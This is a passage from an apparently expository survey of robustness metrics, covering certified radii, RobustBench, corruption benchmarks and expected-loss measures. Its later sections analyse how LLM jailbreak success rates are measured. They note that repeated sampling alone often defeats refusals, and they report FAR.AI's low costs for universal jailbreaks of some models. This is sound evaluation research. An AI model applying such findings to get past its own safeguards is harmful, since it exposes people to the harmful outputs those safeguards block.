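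Zhai and colleagues noticed the steep slope in 2020, but treated it as a numerical problem that made training unstable. They stopped rewarding a radius during training once it passed a limit. Their limit works out at 4σ, above the maximum of 3.8σ that the usual test can certify, so it did little to direct training away from easy inputs.

A large slope doesn't prove that a score is wrong. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 means eliminating nine tenths of the remaining failures, which may be hard, and Sun and colleagues say that improving performance on easy inputs is not necessarily easy. A longer radius is also a real guarantee, but whether it is worth as much as a correct answer on another input depends on the application. For a pedestrian detector it usually would not be, because a larger certified radius for one pedestrian does not help another whom the detector misses even without a perturbation.

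### Seven records that rest on the average

To find out how much the ACR mattered to the field, Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed a new state of the art. Eight of those ten reported the ACR, and seven based their claim on it without showing an improvement at every radius.

The table compares the leading methods with plain Gaussian training, which only adds random noise to the training images. Among the other methods, SmoothAdv trains on attacked images, and CAT-RS uses different training objectives for easy and hard images. The results are for CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, and the last four columns show certified accuracy at each radius.

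| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Consistency | 0.757 | 45.7% | 37.8% | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| MACER | 0.760 | 39.5% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 18.6% |
| SmoothMix | 0.788 | 42.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% | 18.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.790 | 43.7% | 36.9% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |

Every specialised method has a much higher ACR than Gaussian training but gets fewer pictures right. MACER's accuracy at radius zero is 12 percentage points lower, but its ACR is 42% higher. The same pattern appears at the two lower noise levels and on ImageNet. The specialised methods leave more inputs with a p_A near zero, and more with a p_A near one, than Gaussian training does. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain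 people.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the ACR caused the losses. Training for larger radii often reduces accuracy somewhat, whatever score the researcher is trying to improve, and Zhai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they put more weight on robustness in MACER. Someone who needs protection at a radius of 2.0 would also be right to choose CAT-RS over Gaussian training, since it certifies three times as many pictures there.

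A second measurement compares how much easy and hard images influence training. The gradient for a training image describes how the network's weights should change to improve the result on that image, and its size roughly indicates the image's influence. For σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues divided the average gradient size on easy images (p_A above 0.5) by the average on hard images (p_A below 0.5). The ratio was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for Consistency, about 1 for SmoothAdv and SmoothMix, and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which also had the highest ACR of the five. All four specialised methods gave easy images more relative influence than Gaussian training did. The ratio doesn't track the ACR closely, though, as Consistency has a lower ratio than SmoothAdv but a higher ACR.

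### A record from neglecting hard images

The most persuasive evidence is an experiment in which Sun and colleagues set out to raise the ACR by favouring easy images. They started with Gaussian training and made three changes:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the training data, they permanently discarded every image whose p_A was below 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the noise level. This removed 9% of the images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.
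- They showed the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius was larger. The easiest images appeared up to about 1.6 times as often as the hardest.
- Random noise rarely fools a network on an easy image, which leaves little to learn from. They therefore searched for noise of the same overall size that did fool it, and trained on that.

The resulting networks had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels, with 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the new method averaged 0.561, 0.759 and 0.843, so the first two results are practically ties and only the last margin is convincing. On ImageNet, a version without the second change closed 85% to 97% of the gap between Gaussian training and the best earlier method. Even a tie counts against ACR, because a training procedure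 that discards up to two fifths of the images matched the result of several years of research.

The networks' record came with lower accuracy on hard images. At σ = 1, their accuracy at radius zero was 42.0%, more than nine points below Gaussian training, while certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 6.0% to 20.6%.

But the changes had different effects when each was used alone. At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images raised the ACR from 0.562 to 0.627 and barely changed accuracy at radius zero, which fell from 68.7% to 68.4%. Certified accuracy improved at every larger radius. (These comparisons use the Gaussian result from the main experiment. The breakdown lists a weaker Gaussian result, with an ACR of 0.525, which would make discarding look even better.) The specially chosen noise lowered accuracy at radius zero more, to 63.4%. Discarding images substantially lowered accuracy only at σ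 = 1, from 51.5% to 46.8%.

Neglecting hard training images can be legitimate, because some may be unrecognisable under heavy noise and a network that doesn't learn them can do better on the rest. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. But their experiment shows that we can't tell from a higher ACR whether a method improved robustness broadly or did better on some inputs by sacrificing others.

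### Reporting the distribution instead

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the ACR to evaluate randomized smoothing, and they propose two replacements. If everyone uses the same N and α, researchers should report the best certified accuracy their method achieves at each radius, choosing the most suitable noise level for each one. If N and α vary, they should report the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many noisy copies of each input, such as 100,000.

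The distribution shows what share of inputs has a p_A of at least 0.5, at least 0.6 and so on up to 1. One network is better than another at the same noise level if its share is higher at each of these values. A higher p_A generally means a larger radius for any N and α, so the verdict doesn't depend on the budget the way the verdict on the constant classifier did.

Researchers can also use the distribution to predict the results of a test with fewer noisy copies, without running the network again. Suppose a manufacturer can run only 100 noisy copies per picture, accepts a 1% chance of error, and needs a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1. A picture then needs a p_A of at least 0.81. For the record-setting network, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures meet this requirement, so the manufacturer should expect about that certified accuracy. The full test with 100,000 copies gave 36.5%. Researchers can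 reverse the calculation to recover the distribution from the certified-accuracy curves in older papers.

When methods are compared this way, many of the rankings disappear. At σ = 1, CAT-RS is better than SmoothMix and MACER at every p_A, but Gaussian training is better than all of the others for p_A from 0.5 to about 0.65. The record-setting network at σ = 0.5 comes last for p_A below 0.75. Researchers often get no overall winner from this comparison, the inconvenience that led Zhai and colleagues to the ACR. Distributions at different noise levels also aren't directly comparable, because a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 when σ is 0.25 and 1.28 when σ is 1. Comparing networks across noise levels requires certified accuracy at each radius.

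Practice since the critique has been mixed. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) still reported record results in both certified accuracy and ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats ACR as important alongside certified accuracy, and analyses how certified accuracy drops when the evaluator uses fewer copies.

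Three of the four critics, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), follow their own advice in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Their method chooses the noise level separately for each picture, and their main results list certified accuracy at each radius with no average. Readers can therefore see that on CIFAR-10 the method beats its closest competitor at radii from 0.25 to 1.0 but gets fewer unperturbed pictures right (70.5% against 76.5%). They also reuse the network from the ACR critique as a specialist for large radii, which is sensible because it does little else well.

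Two papers from 2026 also rely on certified accuracy. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict certified radii quickly, and they check separately whether it overestimates the radius of borderline inputs, where a small error decides whether an input gets a certificate at all. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) measures certified accuracy for smoothed classifiers at a single radius of 0.25, which avoids favouring easy inputs but doesn't show accuracy at other radii. Some researchers had avoided the ACR before the critique appeared, so these examples don't prove that it changed anyone's habits. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certification more widely lacks agreed criteria, leaving practitioners with no clear way to evaluate competing schemes.

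### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The ACR is a good example. It was a fair summary of networks that nobody had tuned to it, but it became much less informative once researchers used it to choose between training methods and to claim records.

Methods can come to favour easy inputs without anyone deliberately exploiting the score. Most of the methods in the survey don't maximise the ACR directly, and their designers may never have thought about easy and hard inputs. But if researchers try many variants and publish the one with the highest ACR, they will tend to keep variants that favour easy inputs. This explanation is plausible, but the survey and the gradient measurements are only circumstantial evidence for it. To show it directly, we would need to know which variants the researchers rejected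 and why.

Ordinary accuracy is also a mean, but it doesn't fail like this. Each of the n inputs adds at most 1/n to it, so a network can't compensate for a mistake by becoming more certain of an answer it already gets right. A constant classifier on ten equally common classes scores 10% however many tests the evaluator runs. Robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation size avoids the problem for the same reason, although it encourages the tuning to one size that Risse and colleagues suspected.

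Capping the radius would remove much of the ACR's bias. If every radius above 1 counted as 1, the constant classifier in the two-class example would score 0.5 with the usual 100,000 copies, and the classifier that is right on every input would score 1. But choosing the cap means deciding which perturbation sizes matter, and the ACR had seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

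## How the choice of perturbations and attacks changes the score

After choosing a perturbation size, an evaluator must still decide which kinds of perturbation to allow and how hard to search among them for one that makes the network fail. Both decisions change the same network's score. For example, a network may withstand every small pixel change but fail in fog, or withstand one attack but fail under a stronger one.

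### One set of perturbations and one standard attack

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to standardise the perturbations and attacks used to test image classifiers. By then, researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, but it was often unclear which defences worked, because a weak attack makes any network look robust. The team set up a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy at fixed perturbation sizes. In the best-known ranking, for CIFAR-10, an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

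Every network is tested with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, and a picture counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. This is the right way to combine attacks that search the same set of perturbations, because averaging their results would let a weak attack raise the score. Nicholas Carlini had criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for averaging in this way.

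A fixed protocol lets researchers measure progress. On RobustBench, the network from an influential 2018 paper on adversarial training has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, the best network from 2021 has 66.56%, and the current leader, from 2024, has 73.71%. The protocol also exposes defences that don't work, such as four from 2019 and 2020 that score between 0% and 1.35%.

But a stronger attack can change the ranking. An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest figure anyone has found for each network. The table shows what happened to MeanSparse, which is added to networks that are already trained. The first two rows are for CIFAR-10, and the third is from RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes.

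| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, standard attack | With MeanSparse, stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, MeanSparse seems to help under the standard attack, but the stronger search more than cancels the gain. This doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds and the original networks may not have been searched as hard. Another network's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, moving it from near the top to sixteenth place.

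Croce and colleagues try to keep such surprises rare by admitting to their leaderboard only networks that standard attacks can test reliably. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero, like the one with Goodfellow's staircase, and networks with random components. The rule against random components excludes randomized smoothing, so a buyer can't use the leaderboard to compare a smoothed classifier with an adversarially trained one.

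The ranking also doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy the networks lost in becoming robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 98 networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking with conventionally trained ones. On unperturbed pictures, the robust networks averaged 87.5% accuracy, 12.0 percentage points below the best conventional network and 7.6 points below conventional networks with the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust networks trailed the best conventional one by only 5.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the gap between robust and conventional networks with similar architectures was 17.5 points. Bunzel used the standard attack's results and therefore names the MeanSparse network with 75.28% as the most robust, although the leaderboard ranks it second.

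### Noise, weather and a reference network

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a data set for testing robustness to corruptions such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each photograph.

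Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a reference network, the older image classifier AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

corruption error of c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

mean corruption error (mCE) = average of the 15 corruption errors

Researchers multiply the result by 100, so AlexNet scores 100, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a more accurate network, had an mCE of 76.7. This means that its error rate for a corruption was, on average, 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the corrupted pictures. The average doesn't show that its scores for individual corruptions ranged from 57 for changes in brightness to 89 for blur like that of frosted glass.

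Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference network will do, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose that there are only two corruptions and that networks G and H have these error rates:

| | Brightness | Noise | Plain average | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 90% | 70% | 100 |
| Network G | 40% | 60% | 50% | 73 |
| Network H | 30% | 72% | 51% | 70 |

Network G makes fewer errors on average than network H, but H has the better mean corruption error (mCE). The mCE divides a network's error rate on each corruption by a reference network's error rate on the same corruption, then averages the results. The reference network makes fewer errors on brightness than on noise, so a percentage point of improvement on brightness changes the mCE more. If the reference network were always wrong, the mCE would equal the plain average error rate, and G would have the better score.

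*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average alongside the mCE, and warns that different papers prepared ImageNet-C in slightly different ways. Croce and colleagues' corruption leaderboards use plain average accuracy, which needs no reference network.

A network can also get a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore propose a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures before dividing. On this score, the networks they tested barely improved from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks were better on corrupted pictures mainly because they were better on all pictures.

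A network's robustness to attacks can also differ from its robustness to common changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing, which other researchers had already broken with stronger attacks. It still made a network's answers much more stable under small everyday changes, such as a slight tilt or shift of the picture. Anyone relying on an attack-based score would have rejected this defence, though it could be useful for a camera that nobody is trying to fool.

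### Several kinds of perturbation at once

Suppose a network is correct on 60% of pictures under any permitted pixel change, and on 60% under any permitted rotation. The average is 60%, but the share of pictures that withstand both could be anything from 20% to 60%. It is 60% if the same pictures fail under both, and 20% if no picture fails under both, because 80% of pictures then fail under one or the other.

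In general, if the share that withstands perturbation type i is pᵢ, the share that withstands all types lies between

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) and the smallest pᵢ

The range of possible overall scores widens quickly as the evaluator adds perturbation types. If 90% of pictures withstand each of nine types, the share that withstands all nine could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Per-type results can't narrow this range, so the evaluator has to record which types each picture withstands and count the pictures that withstand them all.

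The most ambitious attempt to score networks against many types came from Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, including colour shifts and elastic distortions, at 20 strengths each. That makes 180 attacks per network. Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, they compare each result with a reference:

competitiveness ratio = 100 · (network's accuracy under the attack) / (reference network's accuracy under the attack)

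The reference is a small network trained against that attack. A network with 30% accuracy gets a ratio of 60 if the reference reaches 50%. The ratio avoids penalising a network for an attack that hardly any network can withstand, but it is not an accuracy.

Dai and colleagues rank the networks by their average ratio over the 180 attacks and, separately, by their lowest ratio. The highest average was 67.76 and the highest minimum was 3.30. A ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The top three networks by minimum ranked only fourth to sixth by average, and they had the lowest accuracy on clean pictures.

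The minimum doesn't measure joint behaviour either, because it is the lowest of 180 separate ratios. In the example with pixel changes and rotations, the lower accuracy is 60% whether or not the failures overlap. The share of pictures that withstand all 180 attacks is at most the network's worst accuracy.

None of the 16 networks had trained on all the attacks in the test. The top three in each ranking had trained on between 0.55% and 11.6% of those attacks. The benchmark therefore measures how well a defence carries over to attacks its designers did not foresee, which is closer to real use than a test against the attack used in training. Dai and colleagues also measured how sharply accuracy can change between a training attack and a test attack of nearly the same difficulty. The network with the best average was about four times worse on this measure than the runner-up, although their average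 ratios were close (67.76 and 65.44).

The score researchers look at could affect how they train a network. When Dai and colleagues trained one for longer, its average ratio generally rose but its minimum fell, mainly because of elastic distortions. Adding synthetic training pictures raised the average and left the minimum about the same, so someone who saw only the average would have recommended both changes.

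### What a 1% attack success rate can mean

Researchers who attack language models have no agreed equivalent of a pixel limit, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt. Safety tests usually start from a list of harmful requests that the model should refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get such a request past the model's safeguards. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or attacked prompts that produce the forbidden behaviour.

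The two halves of this definition can give very different numbers. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. An attack success rate of 1% with one attempt per prompt could mean that every prompt gets past the safeguards on 1% of independent attempts, or that one prompt in 100 always does and the others never do. The table shows the share of prompts that succeed at least once.

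| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt succeeds 1% of the time | One prompt in 100 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

The figures in the middle column are 1 − 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of attempts. A test with a single attempt can't distinguish the two models, but an attacker who keeps trying would get an answer to almost any request from the first model and to only one in 100 from the second.

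### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive and 40% of those on an old one do, the trial gives some evidence that the new drug is better. It gives none if survival was measured after two years for the new drug and three for the old one, however many patients take part.

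A meaningful comparison must meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two quantities being estimated are worth comparing. The second is measurement validity, the degree to which a number reflects the property it is said to measure. To check either, an evaluator has to state what counts as a success, which harmful requests the test prompts represent, what the attacker is allowed to do, and how several attempts combine into one result. A precise measurement can still be invalid. An evaluator could define unsafe behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

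A difference in the number of attempts can violate the first condition. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own jailbreaking method and 0.31 for an established rival, GCG, against a version of the language model Llama 2. But they generated 392 answers per prompt with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while they generated only one answer per prompt with GCG. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too and counting any success.

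They then repeated part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers per prompt under each of the original 49 settings of the model. The single-attempt success rate stayed close to 0.2, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts was much higher under settings that made the answers more varied. These settings lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it slightly above zero for many others.

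Two sets of prompts can have the same success rate after one attempt per prompt but different rates after many. If one prompt in five always succeeds and the rest never do, the success rate is 20% after both one attempt and 49. If half the prompts succeed 38% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, the rate rises from 20% after one attempt to 81% after 49.

Sophisticated jailbreaks may add little to the effect of repeated attempts. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 attempts per prompt but tried the unmodified prompts only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified prompts to one of the safest models in that comparison 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak had reached 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different program to judge the answers,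 so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are a good reason to expect any new method to beat plain repetition before it is credited with an improvement.

The choice of prompts can make a rate invalid even if everyone uses the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies. Models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak, and in some categories more than 80%. Many of the prompts are harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the models are very unsafe.

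Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly violate the policy for one prompt and clearly comply with it for two. The other seven were borderline, often because the prompt only asked whether the model could do something. Chu and colleagues had concluded from this category that jailbreaks succeed more than 80% of the time despite an explicit ban. Comparing categories is risky for a similar reason, because if the prompts about hate speech are harder to get past the safeguards than those about adult content, the model will look safer on hate speech even if it isn't.

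The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose that attacks truly succeed at a rate α, and that the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. For one attempt per prompt, the expected result is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. For the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes. For the second, the figures are 76% and 16%. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make the measured rates comparable. If someone has measured both error rates for each system against reliable human labels, solving the formula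 for α recovers the true 0.5 in both cases.

Such reversals happen in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%, so changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable.

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a system that never gives a harmful answer will appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 100 attempts. This could affect Chouldechova and colleagues' figure of 83%, because their judge scored 50 answers to each prompt and could have wrongly flagged any of them. Their experiments also used models that are now several generations old. The same arithmetic applies to current models, though attacks may succeed against them at very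 different rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that testers often attack a model only to find out whether some failure is possible, rather than to produce a rate. For that purpose, a single convincing example is enough.

### Standard jailbreak grades

A standard benchmark can meet many of these objections by giving every system the same prompts, attempts and judge. One of the newest comes from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains shared AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models whose weights are publicly available. They took 264 harmful requests, 24 from each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy, and sent them to every model both plainly and after applying known jailbreaks. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

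Resilience Gap = (share of safe answers to plain requests) − (share of safe answers under attack)

In the benchmark, a panel of language models gives each answer two ratings from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for whether it helps someone carry it out. An answer that condemns a crime and then gives usable instructions gets 0 on the first scale and 2 on the second, while a clear refusal gets 0 on both. Separate rules for each category then turn the ratings into a verdict of violating or not violating, and the share of violating answers determines a relative grade.

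MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, an earlier version, grades systems relative to a reference system. Three systems earned "Very Good" for doing somewhat better than the reference, and none earned "Excellent". A buyer therefore also needs to know how safe the reference system is.

Across the eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose under attack from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. But hardly any of the models had a gap close to this average. The three with at most 31 billion parameters averaged about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, or the judges may have misread some answers. A model that answers every harmful request, attacked or not, also has a gap of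 zero, so a small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe.

The 11.08% also depends on how Maple and colleagues selected the prompts, so it is not the rate at which these models give unsafe answers to harmful requests in general. They first tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models and kept only those that at least two models answered unsafely. From these, they shortlisted the prompts that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers made the final choice. This is a sensible way to find requests on which a jailbreak can make a difference.

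Judge errors distort the gap between the rates with and without an attack less than they distort a single rate, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. By the formula above, the measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. A judge that recognises 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones would reduce a true gap of 10 points to a measured gap of 6. If jailbreaks produce strange answers that confuse the judge, the error rates differ between the two conditions and can create or hide a gap. Maple and colleagues found that their judges tended to flag safe answers as unsafe, and that the error rate was still above their target. They therefore withhold each model's results for individual categories until they can publish them with margins of error.

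The 18.65% understates the threat from an attacker who can try several jailbreaks. The reported results cover 11 jailbreaks. If the benchmark applies each one to every request, the share of requests that get an unsafe answer from at least one jailbreak could be from 18.65% to 100%, for the same reason as with the pixel changes and rotations. The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn conversations, images, and agents that use tools.

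If the protocol stays fixed between releases, developers can tell when a new version of a model is easier to jailbreak. The paired design also lets them see whether the model has become worse at handling plain requests or only at resisting attacks. These comparisons work only if the test measures the same thing each time. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating a procedure exactly doesn't guarantee this, since a developer may have trained the new version on the test. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret for this reason and let only authorised reviewers examine them. As a result, most outsiders can't reproduce the results, whereas anyone can run the attacks behind RobustBench.

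Scores from different versions of MLCommons' benchmark are not yet comparable. MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models in version 0.5 had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating, while three of the eight in version 1.0 did better under attack. The models, jailbreaks and judging rules all changed between versions, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more resistant.

### Effort as the score

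A score can also measure how much effort a successful attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. This resembles the critical epsilon, because FAR.AI fixes the success rate and reports the cost of reaching it.

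In July 2026, it cost FAR.AI $58 to find a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested, and $24 to find one for cybersecurity alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. A buyer can probably interpret these costs more easily than a success rate reported without the number of attempts.

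The prices still depend on the attacker. They apply to someone with FAR.AI's toolkit and little expertise, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI therefore calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The prices also depend on the threshold of three quarters, because an attacker who wants the answer to one particular question needs only one success, which may cost far less.

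## Weighting failures by how often they occur and how much harm they do

Ordinary users, unlike attackers, encounter failures only by chance. How often they do depends on the operational profile, which describes what inputs the system receives and how often. A network's accuracy on a test set predicts its accuracy in use only if the test set contains each kind of input in roughly the proportion found in use, or if the network is equally accurate on every kind.

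Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there should expect 90.7%. If p(k) is the share of inputs of kind k in use, and a(k) is the accuracy on that kind,

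accuracy in use = Σ p(k) · a(k)

A larger test wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the first tester would still measure about 94% with 900,000 cats and 100,000 dogs. The testers need to use the right proportions, or measure each kind separately and apply the weights afterwards.

A language model's reliability also depends on how it is used. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. According to Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of their sets of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second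 should expect a score of 87.3%, while a user with the opposite mix should expect 58.8%.

How often a system fails in use depends on its operational profile as well as on how many faults it has. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM programs in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten. Tests designed to provoke failures, such as jailbreaks, help find faults to repair, but their raw failure rates don't show how often users will see a failure. To estimate that, testers have to know how much more common the difficult cases are in the test than in use, and correct for the difference.

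### When one number is enough

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If c(x) is the average cost of what the system does with input x,

expected loss = Σ p(x) · c(x)

For classifiers, *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) calls this the expected cost and computes it from a matrix with a cost for each combination of true class and decision. Cheng and colleagues' severity table could serve as such a matrix if someone replaced its plus signs with numbers. If every mistake costs 1, the expected cost is the error rate.

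A single number, the expected loss per use, is the right summary if the operational profile and the loss from each failure are fixed and the decision-maker cares only about the average. Over many independent uses, the total loss will be close to the number of uses times the expected loss. The system with the lower expected loss is then the better choice, regardless of any other details about its failures.

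*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) calls expected cost the most general and principled metric for systems that output a decision, and recommends it for all classification tasks. Researchers in speaker verification already use it widely, but accuracy is still the default elsewhere. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) found accuracy was the most common metric at two of the three 2024 conferences it examined, where more than half of the papers used it. Accuracy also assigns costs to mistakes, since it treats them all as equally bad.

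The ranking holds only for the stated profile and harm weights. Suppose a missed pedestrian counts as 100 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. Network P misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty scenes, while network Q misses 3% and raises a false alarm on 1%. If 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian, P has the lower expected harm per scene (0.030 against 0.040). If only 0.1% do, as on a motorway, Q has the lower expected harm (0.013 against 0.021). *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* proposes keeping a set of classifiers that includes the least harmful choice for every combination of harm weights and class frequencies, so that the user can choose once the conditions are known.

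### When the average is not what matters

Someone who fears rare disasters may reasonably prefer a system with a higher expected loss. Suppose system J causes a loss of 1 on every trip, while system K causes a loss of 90 on one trip in 100 and none on the rest. K has the lower expected loss, at 0.9 per trip against 1, but this person may prefer J because it avoids the rare loss of 90.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) describes this kind of measure as the natural criterion when events with large losses are rare. In the worst 5% of trips, J's average loss is 1. K's worst five trips out of 100 have losses of 90, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 18, so J is now the better system. The result depends on the chosen share. K's CVaR is 90 for the worst 1% of trips and 1.8 for the worst 50%, and it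 falls below J's only if the share exceeds 90%.

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines CVaR in the usual way, as the average of all losses at or above a quantile. For K, the 95% quantile is zero, so the formula averages all 100 trips and gives 0.9, the ordinary mean. A dependable system causes no loss most of the time, so an engineer who applies the formula without splitting ties could easily report the mean as the CVaR.

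CVaR is also harder to estimate than a mean because it depends on fewer results. A test with 1,000 trips contains only one trip in the worst 0.1%. Mulumudi and Aminian (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, note that the evaluator must estimate both the cutoff and the average beyond it from the same data, which makes the result unstable when extreme losses are scarce. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, recommends that evaluators set the losses and the share of worst cases before they look at the results, so that they can't choose the share that makes their system look best.

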